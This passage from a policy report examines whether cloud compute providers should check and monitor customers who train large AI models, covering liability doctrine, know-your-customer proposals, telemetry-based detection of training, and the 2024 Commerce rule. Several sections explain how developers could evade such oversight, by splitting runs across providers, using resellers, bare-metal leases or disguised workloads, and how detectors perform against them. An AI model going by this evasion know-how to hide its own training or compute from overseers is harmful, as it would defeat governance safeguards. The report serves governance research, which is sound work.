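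One proposal is that platforms should pay for the net harm, meaning the harm to victims minus the benefit to users. For example, if some content is worth 15 to users and causes 40 of harm to other people, the net harm is 25. The platform should then remove the content if it brings in less than 25 in revenue.

| Platform's revenue | Net value to society of keeping the content | If the platform owes the full harm (40) | If it owes the net harm (25) |
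|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15 | Removes it | Removes it |
| 30 | +5 | Removes it, though keeping it is better | Keeps it |

This works in theory, but a court would have to estimate what users gain, and someone who suffered 40 of harm would receive 25. Spier and Van Loo admit that the estimates will be imprecise, but reply that the present rule, which sets damages at zero, is also a guess. They would raise damages above the harm when victims don't know whom to sue or can't afford to. The adjustment might not matter much for compute providers. If a model could do billions of dollars of damage, the developer's benefit from training it would barely change the total.

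### Strict liability or negligence

Spier and Van Loo would generally use a negligence rule and reserve strict liability for services that carry something like child pornography, where serious harm would occur even if the platform took reasonable care. Strict liability is simpler for a court, which doesn't have to decide what a reasonable platform would have done with technology that changes every year. But it encourages more people to sue, and litigation is expensive. Studies have found that victims receive only about 40 to 57 cents of each dollar defendants pay. A negligence rule produces fewer but longer cases, and it is less likely to cause over-blocking, because a platform that has taken reasonable care can keep a user it has doubts about without being liable for what that user does.

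They would also judge a platform by what it could have done to prevent harm. The court in the Prodigy case erred by looking at what the company had already done, which turned its moderation efforts into evidence against it. Where a platform can't easily find misconduct on its own, they suggest that it should have to act only after receiving a notice, as under copyright law. To protect lawful users, they would let the law require platforms to give users notice and an appeal before removing them, and set a lower standard of care for political speech than for sexual images.

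Hua and Spier have also modelled the choice between the two rules for harm to a platform's own users. In Spier and Van Loo's summary, both rules lead the platform to take the same precautions, but strict liability can give it a more efficient number of users. The difference can arise when a service is free. Suppose a social network charges nothing and earns $8 in advertising from each user. A potential user would get $3 of enjoyment from it but expects to suffer $5 of harm, even though the network is careful. Under a negligence rule, a careful network pays no compensation, so this person stays away, even though joining would create $6 of value overall (3 + 8 − 5). Under strict liability, the network pays for the harm and the person joins.

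If the network charges for its service, this advantage disappears, because the network can charge less under the negligence rule. Compute providers charge for their chips, and the harm that legislators worry about falls mostly on outsiders. The model therefore gives little support for making them strictly liable.

Liability may not slow innovation as much as platforms fear. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers facing low or moderate liability spent more on research as their liability rose, presumably to make their products safer, while those facing very high liability spent less. Their evidence comes from physical products and doesn't show what level of liability would be moderate for a cloud company.

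### Whether *Cox* protects compute providers

*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, and a company can train a prohibited AI model without infringing anyone's copyright. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what a compute provider owes its customers' victims, but much of its reasoning would apply to that question too. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies when people use their tools to infringe, and a company that only rents out the chips is usually further from the misconduct.

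Customers can use rented chips to forecast the weather, design drugs and train lawful models, so a court would be unlikely to find that the service was tailored to crime. Inducement would require some encouragement, such as advertising clusters to companies that other providers had turned away, much as Grokster pursued Napster's users. The provider in the medical-imaging example did nothing like that. If the customer's model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, the reasoning in *Taamneh* would probably protect the provider, because it leased chips on ordinary terms and the attack came much later, after decisions by other people.

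The provider's link to the offence is closer if the offence is the training itself, since it takes place on the provider's own machines. But Thomas wrote in *Cox* that when Congress wants secondary liability, it ordinarily provides for it expressly, so a licensing law that mentioned only AI developers would be a weak basis for suing compute providers. Federal criminal law punishes people who aid and abet a crime only if they intend to help. Legislators who want compute providers to identify their customers, watch for very large jobs and cut off suspicious ones will almost certainly need a statute or regulation that creates those duties, as US export controls do for some remote access to advanced chips.

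There are good arguments that general law already goes further than this. Sotomayor excused Cox because it knew what someone had done but not who had done it. A provider that leases a whole cluster to one company knows who the customer is but may not know what the chips are being used for. If its engineers find out, they have the kind of knowledge Cox lacked. Only two justices took that view, and in a copyright case, but other courts could find it persuasive in aiding-and-abetting cases.

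*Taamneh* also left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. The Court cited a 1943 decision against a drug company that kept selling enormous quantities of morphine by mail to one small-town doctor. A plaintiff could argue that leasing thousands of linked AI chips to a shell company, with engineers on call to keep the job running, is just as unusual.

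Other areas of law are less generous to intermediaries than copyright. In trademark law, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it knows *or has reason to know* is infringing. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes this as an older and potentially broader rule that now differs from those in copyright and patent law. Ochoa predicts that defendants will use *Cox* to attack it. State courts also make their own negligence law, which the Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute doesn't control. Many hold people liable for lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. A victim might compare renting out an AI cluster to lending the car, but a judge may well decide that the two are too different.

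The flat fee that helped Cox avoid vicarious liability wouldn't always protect a compute provider. If a customer rents a cluster only for a prohibited run, the provider's entire fee comes from that run. But the emphasis on profit comes from copyright law's broad form of vicarious liability. Outside copyright, a plaintiff would usually have to show that the provider directed the customer's work.

Most of these theories depend on what the provider knew, which gives it a reason not to find out. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing about wrongdoing if it believes wrongdoing is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The doctrine would apply to a manager who told the engineer in the medical-imaging case to stop asking questions, but not to a provider that had never asked its customers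 anything and so had no suspicions.

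## The research proposal to make compute providers regulatory intermediaries

Two research papers set out duties that a statute could give compute providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to carry out due diligence on the largest users of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader role for providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Both papers focus on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, because training one takes so many chips that few companies can do it.

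### Bank-style checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought it would push customers towards foreign providers, and they preferred supervising the rentals instead. A provider already knows how much each customer uses and can end a rental at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has left the country.

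Under the proposal, full checks would apply only to customers whose total compute exceeded a threshold, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals). The suggested starting threshold was roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's newest models, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers, ask what the chips were for, and look into anyone the customer sublet them to. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear, and the government could order it to cut a customer off.

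Egan and Heim take most of their proposal from banking, which they use as both a model and a warning. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect compute checks to cost much less because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold, and those customers already negotiate with a sales team that wants to know they can pay. They also note that US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. They therefore want substantial penalties for providers that deliberately ignore the scheme, whether or not a customer does any harm.

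### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's work into four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, keep customers' machines separate and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures are good enough against opportunists if the customer is careful too, but not against hackers working for a government. They suggest stricter standards for any provider whose clusters can train frontier models.

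As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who rented which chips and when. It already has most of this information for billing. A law would specify what it must keep and for how long, so that investigators could trace a harmful model back to its developer after an incident. The provider wouldn't have to analyse the records.

A provider acting as a verifier has to do more, because it compares what customers say with what they do. If a customer claims to be training several small models instead of one large one that needs government approval, the provider would check whether the chips' activity matches the claim and ask for evidence if it doesn't. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

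As an enforcer, a provider refuses, limits or ends a customer's access. Providers can easily suspend a whole account, but blocking one forbidden model while leaving the customer's other work running would be much harder, because they normally can't see which model is on the chips.

Of the provider's proposed roles, only the enforcer is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. Verification is meant to meet the information condition, and a provider that reports what it finds is a whistleblower. Security protects the customer rather than restraining it, although a thief it keeps out might be someone a gatekeeper would have turned away.

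In the simplest form of enforcement, the provider checks documents, as an airline does. Before handing over a large cluster, it asks for proof that the developer has notified the government or obtained a licence. Its staff don't have to judge whether a model is dangerous. But a customer who claims to be below the threshold has no document to show, so the provider still needs some way to measure how much compute the job uses.

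### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect technical data about customers' computing jobs to improve their services. The table sorts the kinds of information by how closely they relate to the job itself.

| Information | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
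|---|---|---|
| Names, owners, payment details and internet addresses | Who is renting | Customers can fake much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and how they are connected | Whether the customer could run one very large job | Doesn't show what the customer runs |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on the customer's total compute | Lumps all the customer's jobs together |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether the chips are busy and working together | Customers can disguise it, at a cost in efficiency |
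| Readings inside each machine, such as memory traffic | A closer estimate of the operations performed | May be unavailable if the customer controls the software |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the customer is building | Providers normally can't look |

Compute providers may be able to use power and network traffic to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work through part of the data, exchange results, update the model and start again. The cluster repeats this cycle for weeks, using its chips steadily and exchanging little traffic with the outside world. In inference, separate copies of a model answer requests as they arrive, so the load is less regular and more of the traffic is with the outside world.

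Power use and patterns of data exchange don't show what a model is for. They could be the same for a model that reads X-rays and one that helps to design a pathogen. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider can't confirm which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing confidential code or data. Someone has to test the model itself to find out whether it has dangerous abilities.

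### A run of 10^26 operations

A short calculation shows how much a provider can learn from its bills. In October 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training runs. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the run achieves 40% of that peak, a proportion known as utilisation. If *C* is the total compute, *r* the peak speed and *u* the utilisation, then:

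chip-hours = *C* / (*r* × *u* × 3,600)

That comes to about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million.

Heim and colleagues give a higher estimate for the same amount of compute, around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. With the faster chip assumed here, their run would need only about 38,000 chips. A provider knows which chips it rents out, but it may not know what numerical precision the customer uses, and chips run faster at lower precision. Its estimate of the customer's compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

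The provider can still calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer performs. Even at 100% utilisation, 29,000 chips could perform only about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The provider cannot calculate a useful lower limit, because the customer might leave the chips idle.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in this example would come on days 50 and 80. If the customer reached 100% without passing the checks, the provider would end the customer's access. They think few customers would be near the threshold, since most use either far less compute than a frontier developer or enough to cross it from the start. A customer ordering 29,000 chips would go through the checks before signing.

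The provider can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer trained one model with 10^26 operations or ten models with 10^25 each. Egan and Heim point out that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run, because developers experiment first. If the 69 million chip-hours include those experiments, the largest run may have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 operations. Network traffic can help the provider distinguish these cases. If all 29,000 chips exchange data in step for weeks, they are probably training one model, while ten groups of chips that exchange no data with each other are more likely to be running separate jobs.

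Suppose the medical-imaging company from the start of this report leased 5,000 chips. After two months at the same speed and utilisation, it would have performed about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The provider could be fairly sure that the company hadn't exceeded the threshold on these chips, whatever it was training. But the provider wouldn't know whether the model could read a scan, or whether the company was renting another 50,000 chips from someone else.

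### Splitting the work, resale and whole-cluster leases

The estimate is much less useful when the provider sees only part of the work, or doesn't know whose work it is.

| Arrangement | What a provider sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers at once, each supplying 2,900 chips for 100 days | 10^25 operations | That its job is a tenth of a larger run |
| Ten providers in turn, each supplying 29,000 chips for 10 days | 10^25 operations, at a rate that would reach 10^26 in 100 days | The stages before and after |
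| A reseller that leases all 29,000 chips | The whole run, in the reseller's name | Who is using the chips |
| A customer that runs its own software on the whole cluster | Chips, hours, power and network traffic | Reliable readings from inside the machines |

Researchers call the first two arrangements compute structuring, after the money launderers' practice of splitting deposits to avoid reports. Heim and colleagues propose checking the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch customers who move from one provider to the next. For example, using 29,000 chips for ten days is suspicious even though the total is low.

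Running the parts at the same time is harder to detect but harder to do, because the chips in a training run normally need very fast connections to one another. New methods have relaxed this requirement by letting distant groups of chips exchange results less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that these methods make simultaneous splitting significantly more feasible, and that providers will struggle to detect it unless they share information. Each provider is like the lawyers and auditors in Tuch's account of share offerings, who each see a part of the fraud that looks innocent on its own.

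Competition law may restrict what providers can tell one another about their customers, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance or a new statute. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. This technique won't help if a customer uses a different shell company for each lease.

Heim and colleagues are also optimistic because they expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the present generation, a developer that wants to train the next one and stay under the threshold at every provider would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare chips. That would be very difficult to do secretly. But the argument only works for runs far above the threshold, because a run 50% above it could be split between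 two providers.

Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the most sceptical view to a scholar named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. The survey also cites start-ups that have successfully trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on chips spread across continents. By a standard rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold and far less than a secret frontier run would need.

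*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates possible countermeasures and favours tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. It considers bandwidth caps and internet traffic monitoring likely to fail against a determined developer. Most of the measures it favours are jobs for governments and chip makers. A compute provider could contribute to them but couldn't carry them out alone.

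Resale creates a different problem, because a provider can verify a reseller's owners and still learn nothing about the company using the chips. Cox similarly had no direct dealings with the subscribers of the smaller internet providers it served. Egan and Heim's duty to investigate sublessors would help if the reseller had to make the same checks and pass on the results. Technical data can also give the provider reason to question a reseller's account of its customers. If a reseller claims to serve 500 small businesses but all its chips are working in step, it probably has one very large customer.

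A provider that leases out a whole cluster may know exactly who the customer is but see less of the customer's work. Some customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they install and control all the software. The provider still controls the network but can't rely on software inside the machines to report what they are doing. If the customer also runs the network, the provider may be able to observe little more than how much electricity the cluster uses.

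Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider. A developer that is its own provider has no independent gatekeeper. Heim and colleagues would include such companies in the scheme, but they recognise that developer and provider would share an interest in false reports. They suggest whistleblower programmes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

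### Tests of workload classification

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the evidence that providers could recognise training came mostly from small research datasets. In one, classifiers identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an honest customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a larger test. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, using nine readings that Nvidia chips produce about once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code or data. It detected 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.1% of the other work for training. When customers disguised their work,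 accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

Even the better figures could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 2,000 jobs that customers have described as something other than training, and 20 are in fact training. At those rates the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 61 correctly described jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. A provider that reported every alarm would be crying wolf, as banks do in Takáts's model. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider can make the classifier more cautious about flagging jobs, but then it will miss more training jobs.

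The researchers' largest machines had eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The researchers also assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying software. This is true of most rented machines but not of bare-metal servers, where a customer could falsify the readings.

Physical sensors avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Using only the current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it was not trained on. However, someone has to install and guard the probe, and a test on one chip is weak evidence of how the method would perform across a data centre.

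Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular power cycle of training in a whole facility's electricity supply, an approach that would need only one modest meter. Using only simulated data-centre power readings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations. The strongest disguise they tried could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

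A gatekeeper that can check whether customers are doing the work they declared may not need to recognise every kind of prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and then looked for anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring every chip in a 29,000-chip cluster would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so the provider would have to monitor a sample or act only when many chips triggered alarms together. The method also requires that the reference recording contain only permitted work. If the customer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss training without showing any sign of a fault.

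These tests would be most useful for catching a customer who claims to be running finished models but is secretly training a new one. They would do little in the medical-imaging case, where the customer would readily admit to training and the provider instead needs to know what the model can do.

### Letting customers prove what they did

Confidential computing might eventually resolve some of those questions. It runs code in a sealed area of a chip, which hides the code and data from the machine's owner but can certify what ran there. A customer could prove to its provider that it had run a required safety test, or had not used a certain dataset, without disclosing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) combines this idea with on-chip meters that would count operations.

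Confidential computing can also make a provider's job harder. Egan and Heim note that providers sell it as a guarantee that they can't look at a customer's data. Unless a law or contract requires the customer to produce certificates, it gives the provider another reason not to know what the customer is doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues still considered these methods unproven in commercial use.

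Other methods of closer inspection can slow a workload severely. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that takes detailed readings from the chip to identify different kinds of inference. The readings add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. No provider could run it continuously on a paying customer's jobs, though it might be tolerable for a brief inspection.

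### When capable models need less compute

Even perfect measurement of compute would help only if compute were a good guide to danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Egan and Heim recognised that a threshold would not catch everything, because some specialised models raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons with very little compute. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

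Figures from Anthropic, a leading developer, suggest that the 10^26 threshold is already too high to cover many advanced models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. BackslashN thinks this is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more.

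Nesov's point reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A threshold of 10^26 may still catch the most capable models when a leading company first trains them, but other companies can later reach the same capability with fewer chips as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 7,200 chips over the same 100 days two years later. The figures also weaken Heim and colleagues' argument about splitting, which assumed that a next-generation model would need about ten times the threshold. Most of these models were below the threshold.

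Lawmakers could lower the threshold. If they set it at 10^25 operations, a customer would cross it by running 2,900 chips for 100 days, which would cost about $14 million at the rent assumed earlier. That is still far more than a student or small business would spend, but the scheme would cover more companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Egan and Heim's claim that checks would be cheap depends on there being few customers to check, so each cut in the threshold would make their scheme more like the banks' system.

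A customer's total compute use might be a better guide than the size of a single training run. Developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and a provider can measure a customer's total use much more easily than it can pick out one run. A high total would identify a serious AI developer, but it wouldn't show that the developer was building anything dangerous.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss as an alternative to compute as a measure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. Loss is a closer measure of ability than compute is, but it leaves out whatever the model learns in later stages. A compute provider also can't work it out from chip-hours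 or electricity use, because it is calculated inside the customer's own software. To enforce a limit on loss, the provider would need the developer to report the figure honestly or prove it through confidential computing.

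## US federal and Californian plans for cloud customer checks, 2021 to 2024

The first US plan to make cloud companies check their customers was aimed at foreign hackers. A hacker overseas can rent a virtual machine in the US for a few dollars and attack through it, which makes the traffic look American. By the time investigators can legally demand the renter's name, the hacker may have moved to another machine. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records about them and, if ordered, cut them off.

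President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations on one very large cluster.

The department responded to both orders in January 2024 with one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau runs the department's export controls, but it based much of the proposal on the system of customer checks, records and reports used by banks.

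### Identifying foreign customers

The proposal applied to any US company offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. It covered free trials, virtual machines, whole physical servers and proxy services that relay internet traffic. It also covered US firms that resold other companies' servers. It excluded foreign subsidiaries of US companies because commenters had objected in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order. A hacker could avoid the checks by renting from an American company's subsidiary in Dublin, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's servers.

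Each provider would write a customer identification programme. Before opening an account, it would find out whether the customer was foreign or had any foreign beneficial owner, meaning a person who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. The provider would collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and phone numbers, and log the IP address and time of each visit to the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but the bureau dropped them as unduly burdensome.

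The provider would then have to verify these details well enough to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have to state in its programme what it would do if it couldn't, such as refusing the account, restricting it or monitoring it more closely. It would also have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify the programme to the department every year.

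These clauses required providers to check customers and report, so a provider was liable for lacking a procedure. The word "reasonable" added an element of negligence, since an inspector could decide that a provider's checks were careless.

A provider would have risked a penalty by skipping the checks, but it could have gained by doing them badly. If a customer and all its owners were American, the provider would have had no further duties. A foreign hacker would have wanted to pass as American, and the provider would have saved time by believing it. The experiments with shell companies suggest that passing as American might not be hard. Providers would also have had to tell the department about every foreign customer they failed to verify, so one that accepted weak evidence would have had fewer customers to report.

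### Resellers and training runs

To cover people who rent through resellers, the proposal allowed US providers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification programme. If a provider received evidence that a reseller wasn't checking its customers, or wasn't trying in good faith to prevent abuse, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem.

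This clause made the provider a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, with some leverage, because a reseller refused servers would have to find them outside the US. The clause was weak because the provider's duty to act depended on evidence reaching it. The proposal required providers to "ensure" their resellers complied but set no inspection schedule, so a provider could put off looking into a profitable reseller.

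Under the AI clause, providers had 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. The bureau planned to set the technical threshold separately so that it could update the threshold as AI advanced.

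In one of the bureau's examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm and pays partly in computing credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the firm will use the credits to train such a model. In another, a US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer and finds out midway that the model will meet the conditions after all. The deal becomes reportable at that point, so a check at signing isn't enough.

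The clause did not require the provider to stop anything, so its role was that of a whistleblower.

The duty to report also depended on what the provider knew. The bureau borrowed a broad definition of knowledge from export controls, which includes awareness that something is highly probable and can be inferred when a company consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. The bureau went further in its commentary, referring to transactions that a provider "knows or should know" about, which is close to a negligence standard. Under a narrow reading, a provider that had never measured its customers' use of chips would have had few facts to disregard. The bureau partly anticipated this by requiring every provider to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, so a provider without any would have had to disclose that.

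### Restricting named customers

The proposal would also have let the Commerce secretary forbid or put conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using US servers for cyberattacks or supplying them to attackers, or that the country had a significant number of such people. Before choosing a measure, the secretary would weigh its effect on legitimate business and on US providers' ability to compete. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

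Checking customers against a government list is the simplest kind of bouncer's work, because the government has already decided who is dangerous. But if someone on the list applies under another name, the provider gains by looking less closely, since it keeps a paying customer if it fails to identify them.

The measures would also have been far too slow to stop a hacker who abandons a machine within days. The rule's text gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act, although the bureau's commentary mentioned 30. The power would have worked better against a reseller with an office and a business to lose. A measure against a whole country would have affected many more people, nearly all of them presumably honest.

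### The exemption for firms that watch their customers

A provider could gain an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" (IaaS means infrastructure as a service). It would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity or complaints from victims, then watch for them and respond, perhaps by suspending the account or calling the police. Before approving a programme, the secretary would consider whether the provider helped investigators and had joined an industry consortium for sharing data on abuse. The secretary could withdraw the exemption at any time.

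The exemption would have let a provider monitor its customers' activity instead of checking their identities. It worked like a safe harbour, but it offered relief only from paperwork, since the proposal never made providers liable for harm their customers caused. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs. A large company with its own security team might well have applied, but a small one would have had to build a monitoring system to win an approval that could be withdrawn a month later.

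There is a strong case for monitoring customers throughout the relationship to catch hackers. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report on the exemption by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that identity checks at enrolment would add significant costs without a matching reduction in risk. The institute's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen logins, often for dormant accounts. A hacker who takes over an existing account does not have to open one, so even a perfect check on new customers would miss the attack.

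### Penalties and costs

For each violation, the government could impose a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government wouldn't have had to show that anyone had been hacked.

Setting the maximum penalty at twice the value of the transaction makes it meaningful for large leases. For the run of 10^26 operations described earlier, which cost about $139 million in rent, the maximum would be $278 million. Even at the maximum penalty, a provider that expected to make $28 million in profit on that lease, and to lose the customer if it filed a report, would do better to keep quiet if its chance of being caught was below about one in ten.

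The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because the bureau didn't know how many companies resold cloud services.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms running an identification programme | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Annual cost of checking them | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
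| Annual cost of updating the programmes | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Total annual cost, including other items | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The high estimate counts every telecommunications reseller in the US, though the bureau thought most of them probably didn't resell cloud services. But the number of accounts looks too small, because the low estimate implies that the whole industry would open only 2,000 accounts a year that needed checking. The bureau assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. If one of the four companies that dominate the market had to check a million new accounts a year, it alone would spend $39 million, unless it automated the work.

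The estimate also leaves out honest customers whom providers would turn away or lose to foreign competitors. If a provider makes $1 a month from a small virtual machine, it needs more than three years to earn back a $39 check, and it may stop serving foreign hobbyists. Banks close small accounts for the same reason. Still, even the high estimate is less than half a percent of what US financial institutions spent fighting financial crime in 2022, according to the figure Egan and Heim cite.

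### Objections and the rule's fate

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents infrastructure companies, told the department that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of companies, the privacy of internet users and ultimately national security. ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). In 2021, some commenters had warned that capable hackers would get around identity checks, and others had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

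An industry group has an obvious reason to complain about costs, but its point about evasion is hard to dismiss, because the bureau itself described hackers who switch between accounts and hide behind resellers. The best reply is that the rule was also meant to help investigators. Even if a customer gives a false name, a payment record and a log of internet addresses might be useful, much as an old bank report becomes useful once the police have a suspect.

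Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks as an important step despite their limits. But they urged the bureau not to require reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer that wanted to hide its model from the US government could rent a cluster in an allied country.

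The bureau had also used one set of duties to address two very different problems. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that AI rules are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and who is best placed to prevent it. A hacker needs only one cheap machine, which many companies will rent out. Someone training a frontier model needs a cluster that few companies can supply, so those companies have more leverage and far fewer customers to check. The AI clause made little use of that leverage because it required only a report.

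Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and for the duties over foreign resellers. The 2021 order remains. It rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump extended in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. There is no sign that the department has adopted it since. In November 2026 the bureau used export controls to restrict remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

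### California's rules for computing clusters

California's legislature passed its own plan, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill mainly concerned developers of the largest AI models, but one section covered companies that operate computing clusters. It defined a cluster as machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The section applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

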